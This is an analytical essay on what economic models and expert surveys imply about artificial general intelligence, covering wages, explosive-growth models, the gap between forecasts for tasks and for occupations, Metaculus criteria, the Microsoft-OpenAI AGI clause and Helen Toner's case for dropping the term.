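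The comparison makes prediction look easier than it was, because we know which developments mattered and can pick out the guesses that would have been correct. A thoughtful person in 1700 might just as easily have predicted that most people would be idle, or that landowners would become more powerful than ever. Even after farming was mechanised, people were still needed for other work, and wages, firms and property survived. The example is therefore better evidence about machines that do half of all work than about machines that do all of it.

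The remaining doubt is whether anyone should make confident forecasts, and history supports the sceptics. Cunningham quotes the economist John Horton, who isn't sure that economists have much insight into very large questions. Horton notes that many of the best post-war economists were worse at foreseeing the fate of the Soviet Union than ordinary members of the John Birch Society, a fiercely anti-communist group. But the question of what would happen to the Soviet Union was still coherent, even though those economists answered it badly.

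People this uncertain can say so by giving a wide range. Cunningham applies this point to a survey by the Forecasting Research Institute, in which experts expected only moderate growth even if AI progressed rapidly. Some people had told him that they forecast moderate growth because they believed AGI could either raise or lower output. If the experts had believed this too, assuming rapid progress should have lowered their pessimistic estimates. But it seems to have raised them, which suggests that the experts had a definite opinion about the direction of the effect.

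## What economic models imply if machines can do all the work

Economic models give definite results when they assume that machines can do all valuable work, which in most of these models includes physical work. In the best-known ones, people still earn wages, most income goes to the owners of computers, and output grows at least as fast as the stock of computers. Each result depends on further assumptions, such as how quickly factories can expand or whether anything besides labour and computing is scarce.

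### Comparative advantage and its limit

Some people argue that human workers will always have jobs because of *comparative advantage*. The worker, human or machine, that gives up the least other work to do a task has the comparative advantage in it. Suppose an accountancy firm writes reports for its clients and telephones them. In an hour, a machine can write 60 reports or make 6 calls, while a person can write 2 reports or make 3 calls. The machine is faster at both tasks, but it gives up ten reports for every call it makes. The person gives up only two thirds of a report per call, so she has the comparative advantage in calls.

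Suppose a worker can make 3 calls or write 2 reports in an hour, while a machine can make 6 calls or write 60 reports. The firm still gains by having her make calls, because her hour of calls saves the machine half an hour, in which it can write 30 reports. The same reasoning applies to far better machines, as long as the firm has other uses for their time.

The reasoning also limits her pay. Her hour saves half an hour of machine time, so the firm won't pay her more than that half-hour costs. If a machine rents for $60 an hour, she can earn up to $30. If the rent falls to $1, she can earn only up to 50 cents, even though she still has the comparative advantage in calls. Her wage might stay higher for a few months while the firm waits for more machines to arrive. A minimum wage of $15 wouldn't help her, because the firm would rent the machine instead.

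Running a superhuman system would probably cost well under 10 cents an hour at today's prices, according to a rough estimate in *Applying traditional economic thinking to AGI* (Byrnes, 2025) based on the amount of calculation a human brain does. If so, a person who competed with such a system would earn less than a dollar for a ten-hour day.

A lower money wage doesn't necessarily make her poorer. Serving one client takes 20 minutes of machine time, so when the machine's rent falls from $60 to $1 an hour, the cost of serving a client falls from $20 to about 33 cents. In both cases, her hourly wage covers the cost of serving one and a half clients. If everything she bought became cheaper at the same rate, she could buy as much as before. But if her room still cost $20 a day, she would need 40 hours' wages to pay for each day, so she couldn't afford it.

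### Restrepo's model

Restrepo extends this reasoning to a whole economy. He assumes that total computing grows without limit and that AGI exists, meaning that for every kind of valuable work, some finite amount of computing could replace the people who do it. That amount may be enormous, so a system that needed an entire data centre to cut one person's hair would still count. He treats the "human touch" the same way, arguing that an AI therapist with perfect knowledge of its patient and no fatigue could make up for not being human, although it might be too expensive to use.

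He divides work into two kinds. *Bottleneck work* holds back growth unless the amount of work keeps increasing, and if it doesn't, the price of that work rises without limit. He suggests energy production, logistics, science and national security as examples. *Supplementary work* can stay at the same level while the economy grows forever, and its price has a limit. He suggests crafts, hospitality, the work of judges and perhaps his own profession, academic economics.

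In this model, machines eventually do at least some of every kind of bottleneck work. In the accountancy firm, calls are bottleneck work because every client needs one. Suppose the firm keeps adding machines but uses them only for reports. Its one employee can make 3 calls an hour, and a single machine can write the 30 reports for those clients in half an hour. Any further machine time would produce reports for clients whom nobody had called. An extra call would therefore be worth more and more compared with an extra report. Because a machine can make a call at a finite cost, the firm would eventually do better by using a machine for calls as well.

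Restrepo argues that the result is consistent with the theory of comparative advantage, which many people take to mean that machines and people should each stick to their own tasks. In the economist David Ricardo's original example, with two countries and two goods, Restrepo notes that only one country has to specialise, and a large country may produce both goods. Restrepo (2025) adds in *We Wont be Missed*, the July draft of the same chapter, that the small country makes only one good, and that humanity is the small country in this comparison. In the firm, the person makes only calls, while the machines write all the reports and make the remaining calls.

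Once machines do both tasks, the contributions of machines and people simply add up. If the firm has *Q* hours of machine time and *H* hours of human work, and *Q* is more than half of *H*, then

clients served = 3 × (*Q* + 0.5 × *H*)

An hour of machine time is enough for three clients, and an hour of human work saves half an hour of machine time. Before machines could make calls, the firm could serve nobody without human workers. Now it could serve clients with machines alone. Restrepo proves that the whole economy approaches the same form:

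output = *A* × (computing + the computing that human workers save)

*A* is the output that one unit of computing produces. Each worker counts as the amount of computing needed to replace her in the task of hers that is hardest for a computer. If only people do some of the supplementary work, they add less than the full amount of computing needed to replace them. The table applies the firm's formula to one hour of human work.

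| Hours of machine time | Clients served | Worker's pay, in clients | Labour share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.5 | 1.5 | 33 percent |
| 10 | 31.5 | 1.5 | 4.8 percent |
| 100 | 301.5 | 1.5 | 0.5 percent |
| 1,000 | 3,001.5 | 1.5 | 0.05 percent |

Her pay stays the same while the labour share, the part of income that goes to people for their work, approaches zero. In the last row, the firm would serve 0.05 percent fewer clients if she stopped working. The chapter's title refers to the model's implication that nobody would miss half of the workers if they stopped, whereas today the economy would collapse without them.

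Whether AGI has made her richer depends on the starting point. With no machines, she would need 5 hours and 20 minutes to serve one client, so she would earn the equivalent of about 0.19 clients an hour. If machines were plentiful but could only write reports, each hour of her calls would let the firm serve 3 clients, and she could earn nearly all of that because machine time would be almost free. Once the machines can also make calls, her pay drops to the equivalent of 1.5 clients an hour.

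Restrepo proves that total wages in the AGI economy are at least as high as in an economy where computers do no work. If they weren't, workers could set up a zone without AGI, produce in the old way and earn their old wages. But the theorem doesn't rule out a fall in wages from the year before AGI. In the firm, the worker's pay halves at the last step, even though she is still much better off than she would be without any machines.

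How far and how fast wages fall depends on what had been limiting automation. If engineers already know how to automate a task but computing is too expensive, machines take it over gradually and total wages rise throughout the transition. If computing is plentiful and only the algorithm is missing, everyone with a given skill suffers a sudden pay cut when somebody finds the algorithm for the last task that needed that skill.

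The zone without AGI would also need land. Restrepo concedes that his proof fails if other resources are scarce, because the zone would have to compete with the rest of the economy for them. He thinks the damage would be limited because AGI could help expand the supply of land and energy, and because combined wages and rents would still rise, though workers who own no land might not share in that gain.

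People also cannot escape the limit on wages by moving into supplementary work. A restaurant might keep its human waiters for ever, but only because competition for the job would keep their wages below the cost of the computing that could replace them.

The labour share reaches zero only in the long run, which could be far off. Restrepo cites estimates of about 10²¹ operations per second for all of today's computers and between 10¹⁶ and 10¹⁸ for one human brain. On these figures, eight billion brains have between 80,000 and 8 million times the capacity of all computers. If replacing a person took as much computing as a human brain does, and the world's computing doubled every year, computers would match all those brains in 16 to 23 years. Even then, people could receive about half of all income.

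### Work that might remain

Susskind makes the stronger assumption that machines do every economically useful task more productively than people, but he still expects some work to remain for people. Comparative advantage is one reason, though he stresses that the remaining work may not pay a living wage. In his own models, people crowd into a shrinking set of tasks and their wages fall towards zero. In Restrepo's, wages stay above zero because computing always has other uses and so keeps its price. Workers do better in some other economists' models, but only if the economy keeps creating tasks in which people have the comparative advantage.

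Customers may also want a person to do some jobs, as they do with chess. Susskind adds that people may believe a human morally ought to do certain things, such as sentencing a criminal or deciding whether to end medical treatment. The limit on wages wouldn't apply to this work, because no amount of computing could replace the person.

Some moral reasons for wanting a human judge would last longer than others. People may want one because human judges make fewer mistakes or give clearer explanations, but better software would eventually remove that reason. It would not answer the objection that only a being who can be held responsible has the right to punish another, though Susskind suspects that even people who hold this view would find it harder to keep as the machines' results improved. A country also needs far fewer judges than it has workers, so moral objections would have to protect many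 other jobs for most people to make a living.

### Cunningham's calculation

Restrepo models where an economy with AGI ends up, and Cunningham, in a draft, estimates how fast it would get there. Cunningham assumes that there are 100 million AI systems, each able to do everything a person can, and that their number doubles every year. He chose 100 million because he expects computers in 2030 to have roughly the power of 100 million Nvidia H100 chips. For simplicity, he assumes all the AI systems are in the United States.

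He then uses a standard formula, the Cobb-Douglas production function, with a labour share of two thirds:

output = productivity × capital^(1/3) × labour^(2/3)

Cunningham states that if labour doubles each year, output will rise by a third each year. The formula gives a rise of 59 percent, because two to the power of two thirds is about 1.59. Doubling capital alone would raise output by 26 percent.

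Total labour would less than double in the early years, because the United States also has about 170 million human workers, whose number stays roughly the same. If the 100 million systems become 200 million, total labour rises from 270 to 370 million, and output rises by 23 percent. Output grows by 33 percent the next year and 43 percent the year after, and its annual growth gradually approaches 59 percent. His figure of a third is about right for the second year and too low for all later years.

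He adds that output would soon roughly double every year, because a richer economy could also build more capital. This is correct in the standard model, though it would take several years. Suppose that labour doubles every year, the country invests a fifth of its output, its capital is initially worth three years of output, and 5 percent of that capital wears out each year. Output then grows at about 60 percent a year at first, and at more than 80 percent after six years.

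The starting number is the weakest part of the calculation. An H100 performs roughly 10¹⁵ operations per second, so matching one person would take between 10 and 1,000 chips by the brain estimates Restrepo cites. The same hardware would then equal between 100,000 and 10 million workers. But even the lowest figure would reach about 100 million after doubling every year for ten years, so an error in the starting number would change the date more than the outcome.

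Cunningham considers the objection that firms would take decades to adopt the technology. He supposes that actual output closes only 3.5 percent of the gap to potential output each year, a half-life of 20 years. If potential output doubles every year, it reaches 32 times its original level after five years. In the fifth year, closing 3.5 percent of the gap would add more than the whole original economy, bringing actual output to nearly three times its original level.

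This reply assumes that potential output doubles every year, but doubling labour alone wouldn't achieve that. If potential output instead grew 59 percent a year, it would be about 10 times its original level after five years, and actual output would be about 1.7 times its original level. Actual output would still double by the sixth year, so the reply still holds. It is more doubtful that firms could keep closing the same share of the gap as it widened. Past technologies spread at that speed when potential output wasn't so far above actual output. Closing 3.5 percent of a thousandfold gap in one year would mean building the equivalent of 35 of the original economies.

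He answers the objection about bottlenecks by saying that AGI, as he defines it, can do everything a person can. If production still depends on a human worker, the economy hasn't reached AGI yet. This deals with labour bottlenecks, but the time it takes to build a power station can also delay production. He accepts that land, energy and minerals must eventually limit growth.

Such limits look distant in the Cobb-Douglas formula because extra labour makes up for missing capital fairly easily. Substitution is harder in a formula where output is 1 divided by (1/(3 × capital) + 2/(3 × labour)). If capital stays fixed at one unit, doubling labour from one unit to two raises output from 1 to 1.5, the next two doublings raise it to 2 and then 2.4, and no amount of labour can raise it above 3. AI workers could build more capital, but the growth rate would then depend on how fast they can build factories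 and power stations, which the number of workers doesn't determine.

Cunningham also says that when he worked at OpenAI, he used to argue that a large supply of artificial workers might be worth little, because companies can already hire people over the internet, often cheaply, yet spend only modest amounts on online labour. He now thinks the difference lies in the quality of the work, because many well-paid people do their entire jobs online.

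### Models in which output becomes infinite

Some models give a stranger answer, in which output becomes infinite at a finite date. Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, mention a 2023 review by Philip Trammell and Anton Korinek of models in which AI automates both production and research. Better technology then produces more output, which pays for more research, which improves the technology further. Economists can represent this loop with a single equation:

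d*A*/d*t* = *A*^(1+φ)

*A* is the level of technology, and output rises with it. The left side is the speed at which technology improves. If φ is zero, technology grows exponentially, at a constant percentage rate. As technology advances, that rate falls if φ is below zero and rises if φ is above zero.

To put this in years, suppose that *A* starts at 1 and multiply the right side by an initial growth rate *g*. The solution is

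*A* = (1 − φ*gt*)^(−1/φ)

and it becomes infinite when *t* reaches 1/(φ*g*). With φ equal to 1 and an initial growth rate of 2 percent, the first doubling takes 25 years, the second 12.5, the third 6.25, and so on. Infinitely many doublings fit into 50 years. With φ at 0.5, they fit into 100 years.

No real economy could produce an infinite amount of anything, so at least one of the assumptions behind the result must be false. This doesn't show that the false assumption is AGI, because the equation isn't specific to machines and would give the same result for human researchers if φ were above zero. Restrepo also shows that AGI doesn't imply infinite output, using a version of his model where machines do all scientific work as well.

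In that version, ideas become harder to find as technology advances, and β measures how much harder. The long-run growth rate of output is the growth rate of computing multiplied by (1 + 1/β). If computing grows by 30 percent a year and β is 2, output grows by 45 percent a year, which is extremely fast but still leaves output finite at every date.

The model avoids explosive growth partly because Restrepo assumes that computing grows at a fixed rate regardless of the economy's size. If firms instead spent a fixed share of output on new computers, and computers never wore out, his equations would lead to explosive growth, with φ equal to 1/(1+β). The machines would have the same abilities in both cases, so the difference in growth comes from how fast people or machines can turn output into more computers.

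The problem is therefore most likely the assumption that the same equation holds at every level of output. In a simple physics formula for water circling a drain, speed is inversely proportional to distance from the centre, which implies infinite speed at the centre. This is a flaw in the formula, not evidence that the concept of a drain is incoherent. The formula works well a few centimetres out but fails near the middle, where it ignores friction and the hole in the water.

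With φ at 1 and initial growth of 2 percent, output is ten times its original level after 45 years and a hundred times after 49.5. An economist who thought that land and energy would allow a tenfold increase but not a hundredfold one could similarly use the equation for the first 45 years and ignore the rest. The breakdown argument is right about those last few years, since the model gives no usable information about them.

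### Byrnes's trilemma

Byrnes argues that AGI would bring three well-supported principles of traditional economics into conflict:

- **A**: When the population grows, wages may fall for a while, but people find new productive things to do and labour keeps its value.
- **B**: When demand for a product grows, its price may rise for a while, but manufacturers make more of it and the price comes down again, often below its old level.
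- **C**: The world economy does not keep growing by far more than 100 percent a year.

An AGI is both a worker and a manufactured product, made of chips, electricity and robots. Its price should stay high by principle A but become low by principle B. Manufacturers have a strong motive to build more systems whenever the price is high, and skilled AI entrepreneurs have a strong motive to find new uses for them whenever it is low. Byrnes concludes that supply and demand would keep increasing each other, causing explosive growth, so anyone who accepts A and B has to give up C. He assumes for the sake of argument that markets and the rule of law survive and that AI doesn't take over, although he considers this doubtful.

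Discussing the post with readers, he explains why he takes principle A seriously for machines. If a trillion hammers appeared in his town, nearly all would be worthless, because people need only so many. But a trillion AGIs could look for new work themselves. He thinks most economists overlook this because their training leads them to classify AGI as capital, like hammers.

The best reply comes from a reader who asks what the price is being compared with. In the accountancy firm, an hour of machine time always serves three clients, so its price stays high compared with what it can produce. But as the firm adds machines, each hour's share of total output falls, from about 1 percent with 100 hours to 0.01 percent with 10,000. Principles A and B can both be true in these different senses. They conflict only if one ambitious worker's output remains a roughly constant fraction of the whole economy.

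Whether principle C must be given up depends on how fast supply and demand move, and principles A and B cover only the direction. If a chip factory takes years to build and a power line takes longer, A and B could both hold while the economy grows by 10 percent a year. Byrnes therefore needs a further premise about how quickly producers can expand, such as Cunningham's yearly doubling. If that premise is true, C is the right principle to give up, because it only summarises how economies have grown so far. The trilemma is then an argument for fast growth and gives no reason to think that AGI is incoherent.

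Another reader points out that principle A protects people less than it appears to. In an economy with a hundred AIs for every person, unemployment could be only 1 percent while every human was out of work.

### What forecasters expect from rapid progress

The forecasts in the survey by Karger and colleagues are very modest compared with what these models imply. The Forecasting Research Institute and its partners ran the survey between October 2025 and February 2026, asking for predictions about the American economy. After eligibility checks, the results cover 69 economists, 52 AI experts from companies and policy organisations, 38 *superforecasters* (people with an outstanding record of accurate predictions) and 401 members of the public.

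Respondents considered three scenarios for what AI could do by 2030. In the "rapid" one, AI systems "surpass humans in most cognitive and physical tasks". They outdo all freelance software engineers, paralegals and customer service agents, do years of research in months or days, and write books good enough to win a Pulitzer Prize. Robots can help in any home or factory in the world. An ability counted only if the system was as cheap and reliable as people are today. Respondents were told that the scenarios described capabilities, and that laws, social norms or technical difficulties might delay their use.

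| Group (median forecast of annual growth) | Overall expectation, 2045–49 | Rapid scenario, 2025–29 | Rapid scenario, 2045–49 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 2.5 percent | 3.3 percent | 3.5 percent |
| AI experts | 3.0 percent | 3.7 percent | 5.3 percent |
| Superforecasters | 2.5 percent | 3.7 percent | 4.0 percent |
| General public | 2.8 percent | 3.5 percent | 4.5 percent |

Economists gave the rapid scenario a 14 percent chance on average. If it happened, they expected the labour share to fall from about 55 percent to 45 percent by 2050. In the slow scenario, where AI remains a capable assistant, the median economist expected growth of 2 percent a year. After 25 years, the economy would be about 40 percent larger in the rapid scenario than in the slow one. The US economy grew by about 4 percent a year in the two decades after the Second World War.

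One possible explanation is that the respondents were unrepresentative. The organisers invited 4,866 experts, and only 147 completed the survey, which took about eight hours. Only two of the 69 economists in the results were among those the organisers had classed as well known. The economists who took part were also younger and more often European than those invited. Karger and colleagues adjusted the results for experience and region, but this made little difference. They couldn't adjust for opinions that might have led people to refuse, but AI experts and superforecasters also predicted growth far below the 30 percent that some researchers have discussed.

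Another explanation is that the rapid scenario requires machines to do only "most" tasks. Cunningham thinks the scenario is close to his own definition of AGI, but his definition requires machines to do *every* task. If a machine could write any number of reports for the accountancy firm but couldn't make calls, the firm's output would still be limited by the calls its human workers could make. An economist who expects machines to remain unable to do some essential tasks can therefore predict moderate growth without contradiction.

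But bottlenecks alone don't easily explain figures this low. Suppose machines do half of all work at almost no cost, people have to do the other half, and each half is useless without the other. If the workers whom machines replaced all moved into the remaining work, twice as many people would be doing it and output could double. Economists did expect labour force participation to fall from 62 to 55 percent of adults by 2050 in the rapid scenario, but that would still leave a gain of about 77 percent. To arrive at 40 percent, they must also have expected machines to go unused in much of the work they could do, or displaced workers to struggle to move into the remaining work.

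Their written explanations support this. Economists most often gave slow and uneven adoption as the reason for modest growth, citing the decades that passed before electricity, cars and personal computers measurably raised productivity. In another answer, the median economist predicted that even in the rapid scenario, people would use generative AI in only 62 percent of working hours in 2050, twenty years after the systems became able to do most tasks. Economists also mentioned shortages of energy and chips, trade wars and an ageing population.

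Some respondents feared that rapid progress might bring unrest or catastrophe, which would lower the average outcome. One economist described a loss of control over AI that would destroy most of civilisation and reduce growth to zero. But Cunningham noticed that respondents' pessimistic growth estimates were higher in the rapid scenario. For 2045–49, the median economist saw a 10 percent chance of growth below 0.4 percent overall, and a 10 percent chance of growth below 1.0 percent in the rapid scenario.

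Some respondents may also not have fully accepted the scenario. Cunningham argued in 2025 that people who disagree about the economic effects of AI mainly disagree about how capable it will become. Karger and colleagues tested this by statistically separating the two sources of disagreement and found that economists differed mainly about what very capable AI would do to the economy. Their test assumes that respondents understood the scenarios in broadly the same way. If one economist pictured the rapid scenario as a world of excellent tools and another as a world of artificial workers, the test would count their disagreement about capabilities as one about economics. A future survey could check for this by asking respondents which tasks they think would still need a person in 2050, and why.

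## Replacing the idea with an event that can be checked

An *operational definition* states which observation would settle whether a term applies. The physicist Percy Bridgman popularized the idea in 1927 by arguing that a concept such as length means nothing more than the operations people use to measure it. A driving test works similarly. The examiner only has to see whether the candidate stops at the red light and parks without hitting anything, so she doesn't need a theory of good driving.

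People who disagree about what good driving is can still agree about who passed a driving test. But someone can pass by memorising the local routes and then drive badly everywhere else, and an excellent driver from a country with different road signs can fail. A test for AGI could also be precise and still let in the wrong systems or keep out the right ones. Bridgman accepted that, strictly speaking, two ways of measuring define two concepts, even if everyone uses the same word for both. A forecaster who replaces "AGI" with a test gets an event that people can check, but has to show separately that this is the event people cared about.

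### Every task and every occupation

The best evidence that wording changes forecasts comes from the survey by Grace and colleagues. In October 2023 they wrote to researchers who had published the year before at one of six leading AI venues, and they received responses from about 15 percent of the 18,459 working email addresses. The invitations offered $50 and described the subject only vaguely, to avoid attracting people with strong views about it. According to AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023), the questions were nearly identical to those in the 2016 and 2022 rounds.

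The survey had two questions about complete automation. One, with 1,714 answers in the analysis, was about "high-level machine intelligence", or machines that do "every task better and more cheaply than human workers". The other, with 774 answers, was about "full automation of labor", the point at which someone could build machines to do any occupation better and more cheaply than human workers. Both questions excluded work for which being human is an advantage in itself and included the instruction "Think feasibility, not adoption."

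In the combined forecast, machines have a 50 percent chance of doing every task by 2047, but don't reach a 50 percent chance of doing every occupation until 2116. This is odd, because occupations consist of tasks. If machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people, it is hard to see which occupation they couldn't do. "Every task" also includes things nobody does for a living, so if anything that milestone should come later.

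The gap has appeared in every round. It was 75 years in 2016 and 104 years in 2022. The Hungarian news site Portfolio covers the latest round, which AI Impacts carried out in December 2024 and published in September 2026, in *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026). It reports that the 1,580 respondents gave 2042 for tasks and 2098 for occupations, a gap of 56 years.

The format of the question also matters. Half of the respondents in 2023 had to name the year in which the chance would reach a given percentage, and the other half had to give the chance by a given year. Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, lists the median answers before any statistical processing:

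| What respondents estimated | Every task | Every occupation |
|---|---|---|
| Years until the chance reaches 50 percent | 20 | 70 |
| Chance within 10 years | 10 percent | 0 percent |
| Chance within 20 years | 30 percent | 2 percent |
| Chance within 40 years (tasks) or 50 years (occupations) | 50 percent | 10 percent |

The typical researcher asked to name a year gave machines a 50% chance of being able to do every task by 2043. The typical researcher asked for percentages didn't reach 50% until 2063. When the questions were about occupations instead of tasks, the dates were 2093 and some time well after 2073, respectively. Researchers were randomly assigned to different versions of the questions, so the groups should have held similar opinions about AI, and the differences in their answers must come from the questions.

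### Inconsistent answers to a clear question

Grace and colleagues say they don't know what explains the gap between the answers about tasks and occupations, but they mention two differences between the questions besides the definitions. Only the question about tasks told respondents to assume that science would continue without major disruption. And before the question about occupations, respondents had to estimate when truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers would be automated, and then think of a job likely to be among the last automated.

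The assumption about disruption can't easily explain such a large gap. In Adamczewski's recalculation by the original method, the chance that machines can do every task reaches 80 percent in 2110. To bring that down to 50 percent, respondents would have to think there was an almost 40 percent chance that some disaster would prevent automation for the rest of the century. A more plausible explanation is that the list of jobs affected the answers. Someone who has just thought about surgeons, and then about the hardest job to automate, has a demanding case in mind, while someone who reads "every task" may picture a typical task and overlook the word "every".

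Respondents may also have misread the question about occupations as one about diffusion. A RAND report by Sarma and colleagues, drafted by language models and checked by researchers, describes full automation of labour as requiring "not just capability but also economic deployment", although the question was explicitly about capability alone. If RAND's reviewers missed this mistake, some busy researchers filling in a survey probably made it too.

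The questions may still have a clear meaning, since the way a question is presented can change people's answers even in arithmetic. In one experiment, the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman gave students five seconds to estimate a product. The median estimate was 2,250 among students who saw 8 × 7 × 6 × 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 and 512 among those who saw the same numbers in ascending order. The correct answer to both is 40,320.

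Adamczewski shows that the survey's question format also strongly affected answers about retail salespeople, a familiar occupation. When respondents were asked for the chance of automation by 2043, the median answer was 50 percent. When others were asked for the year in which the chance would reach 50 percent, about 85 percent named 2043 or earlier. Since researchers give unstable answers about automation even when the job is familiar, the instability of their answers about AGI is weak evidence that the concept is faulty.

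But the respondents may not have been inconsistent. *AI Impacts 2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* explains that some participants answered about tasks and others about occupations. The results therefore don't show that any one person gave contradictory answers. A researcher might think that an occupation involves more than its tasks, such as knowing which task to do next or noticing that a client has asked for the wrong thing. She could then consistently give a later date for occupations, although it is unclear why noticing the client's mistake isn't itself a task.

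A follow-up survey could separate these explanations by asking the same people both questions and pointing out that the first event seems to imply the second. If respondents then moved their dates together, their original answers were inconsistent. If they kept the dates apart and could name something that occupations require and tasks don't, they had two different, coherent events in mind. The results would support the charge of incoherence only if respondents could neither reconcile the dates nor explain the difference.

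Adamczewski treats the questions as two versions of one and combines the answers, which gives a median of 2073. He also wants to stop people from choosing the date they prefer. Of the first 20 articles he found that cited the survey, seven reported at least one of the dates. Six of those gave only the date for tasks, and none gave only the date for occupations. That is a good reason to publish the dates together, but 2073 is a forecast only if both groups of respondents had the same event in mind. Adamczewski concedes in a footnote that a purist might call expert opinion "undefined or unstable".

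### What would count on Metaculus

The forecasting website Metaculus avoids phrases like "every task" by listing tests. Its question about the first "weakly general" AI requires a single system to do four things:

- pass a Turing test of the kind set for the Loebner Silver Prize, a former contest for chatbots
- score at least 90 percent on puzzles about what a pronoun refers to
- do better than three quarters of students on the mathematics section of the SAT, an American university entrance exam, from images of the pages
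- explore all 24 rooms of the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge* after less than 100 hours of play

The website's other question, about the first general AI system, has harder criteria. The system must pass a two-hour Turing test with judges who are trying to expose the machine, score high marks on a wide range of exam questions and programming problems, and, with suitable robot hands, assemble a complicated model car from instructions.

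These criteria are far more precise than "most economically valuable work", and they don't depend on wages or on how jobs change. But they produce some strange results. The system that takes the SAT must have had fewer than ten such exams in its training data. This condition made sense as a way to exclude memorisation, but developers train large models on much of the internet, which contains many more than ten, so a model could fail it even if it does research mathematics. A system could also build the car and pass every other test and still be unable to keep a small company's accounts for a year, because no test on either list lasts that long.

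In late July 2026 the median forecasts were August 2028 for weakly general AI and October 2032 for the harder question. Grace and colleagues report earlier Metaculus medians of 2039, forecast in 2023, and 2031, forecast in 2025.

The Forecasting Research Institute, which also ran the survey on growth, uses a definition closer to the supposition. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) defines AGI as better than the 90th-percentile professional in every occupation that isn't mainly physical. In the spring of 2026, the institute asked its panel when most panellists would agree that AGI exists. The median expert gave an 80 percent chance that this would happen before 2100, and 2050 as the median year if it did. Superforecasters gave 2047 as the median year. Because the median year assumes that AGI arrives before 2100, a forecaster who holds both of the experts' median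 views gives AGI by 2050 only a 40 percent chance, half of 80 percent.

Asking whether panellists agree makes the event checkable without a list of tests, since the institute can count the votes. But the forecast then becomes partly a forecast of other people's judgement. In October 2026, the news site Cybernews polled 103 researchers, defining AGI as a system that can do a wide range of intellectual tasks, including tasks outside its training, at least as well as a well-trained person. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* reports that 22.3 percent thought such a system already existed, 19.4 percent expected it in three to five years, and 3.9 percent thought nobody could ever build one. The sample is small, but the result shows that researchers can share a definition and still disagree about whether AGI already exists if the definition doesn't include a way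 to test for it.

### How much of the spread is due to wording

| Event | Who answered | Median |
|---|---|---|
| Metaculus, weakly general AI | about 1,800 forecasters, July 2026 | August 2028 |
| Metaculus, first general AI system | about 1,900 forecasters, July 2026 | October 2032 |
| Every task, better and more cheaply | AI researchers, December 2024 | 2042 |
| Every mainly non-physical occupation, above the 90th percentile | experts on the institute's panel, spring 2026 | 2050, if before 2100 |
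| Every occupation, better and more cheaply | AI researchers, December 2024 | 2098 |

The earliest and latest dates are 70 years apart. The two dates from AI researchers, which come from the same survey, are 56 years apart. Differences in wording could therefore produce about four fifths of the spread, even if everyone agreed about how AI will develop.

The other comparisons are harder to interpret because the respondents and survey dates changed along with the definition. The institute's definition leaves out physical work, which should make its date earlier than the date for every task, but it is eight years later. The 90th-percentile standard may explain some of the gap. The panel may also be more sceptical than the researchers who answered the AI Impacts survey.

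Better definitions wouldn't remove most of the disagreement between individuals. When Grace and colleagues asked for the year in which machines would have an even chance of doing every task, the middle 70 percent of answers ranged from 7 to 50 years away. The respondents had all read the same words, although they may have pictured different things. This 43-year range is nearly as large as the effect of replacing "task" with "occupation", which moved the median in that format from 20 years to 70. Sarma and colleagues conclude that definitions explain only some of the disagreement over dates, since people in the same organisation, with the same training and data, often reach very different conclusions.

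### A contract that depended on the word

Forecasters can tolerate some ambiguity about what counts as AGI, but in a contract it can cost the parties more money. When Microsoft first invested in OpenAI in 2019, OpenAI excluded AGI from the technology it licensed to Microsoft, so a great deal of money depended on when AGI would exist. The news site The Information reported in December 2024 that the companies had later agreed to count AGI as achieved once OpenAI had developed systems able to generate about $100 billion in total profits for its early investors.

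Accountants can check profits, but profits are a poor guide to ability, and a running total is a worse one. A company that earned $5 billion a year would reach $100 billion in 20 years without improving its product. The phrase "able to generate" also leaves room for a dispute before the money arrives, because OpenAI could claim that its latest system will earn that much and Microsoft could disagree.

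In October 2025 the companies announced a different arrangement, under which an independent panel of experts would have to verify any declaration of AGI by OpenAI. The new terms also reduced the consequences of such a declaration. Microsoft would keep its rights to OpenAI's models and products until 2032, with or without AGI. Its rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods would end in 2030 or when the panel confirmed AGI, whichever came first. OpenAI would share its revenue with Microsoft until the panel confirmed AGI.

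A panel can consider what a system does, which a profit test ignores. But the announcement didn't say which tests the experts would use. A panel whose members agree with Chen and colleagues, who think language models already have general intelligence, would presumably reach a different verdict from one that Marcus chose. This may not matter for a contract. A jury's verdict on whether a driver was reckless settles who pays, even though another jury might have decided differently. It matters more for a forecaster, who would have to predict the verdict of experts whose names and criteria she doesn't know.

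### Toner's case for dropping the word

Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher and former OpenAI board member, thinks people should stop using the term AGI, though she doesn't claim that it is contradictory or meaningless. She calls it a "fuzzy cloud" of related ideas and observes that love and justice are fuzzy too. A fuzzy word is useful as long as it gives the listener roughly the right idea.

In her view, "AGI" worked well as a term in the early 2000s, when AI systems could read postcodes or detect credit card fraud but do nothing else. Those systems were so far from meeting any definition of AGI that the differences between definitions hardly mattered. Today's systems meet some definitions and fall well short of others. One speaker may use "AGI" for a chatbot with a web browser and another for machines that could run civilisation without people. The uneven abilities of AI systems make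 this worse, because systems can meet one definition years before they meet another.

Suppose AI meets the easiest definition five years before the hardest. When both are about 40 years away, the gap matters little, but when the easiest is two years away, the gap determines whether to prepare now. This is a good argument about conversation and planning, but the AI Impacts surveys suggest that the choice of definition began to affect forecast dates much earlier than Toner thinks. In 2016, AI was far from meeting any of the usual definitions, and researchers' forecasts for tasks and for occupations were already 75 years apart.

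One reader replied that the confusion is partly deliberate, because people who want to claim a great achievement have a motive to lower the standard. The reader expected the same to happen to "superintelligence", a term Toner still finds useful for AI far beyond today's. If the reader is right, a new term will keep its meaning only if other people can check whether it applies.

Toner recommends that anyone who expects AI to change the world abruptly name the milestone that would cause the change. She suggests four:

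- AI that fully automates AI research, which could set off an intelligence explosion, with machines designing ever better machines
- AI as adaptable as people, which could cause massive and permanent job losses
- AI that no longer needs people for energy, chips or anything else, and could do without them
- AI that is conscious or otherwise deserves moral consideration

Linking each milestone to a consequence improves on "AGI", because two people who disagree can see whether they disagree about the milestone or about what would follow from it. But some milestones would be much easier to verify than others.

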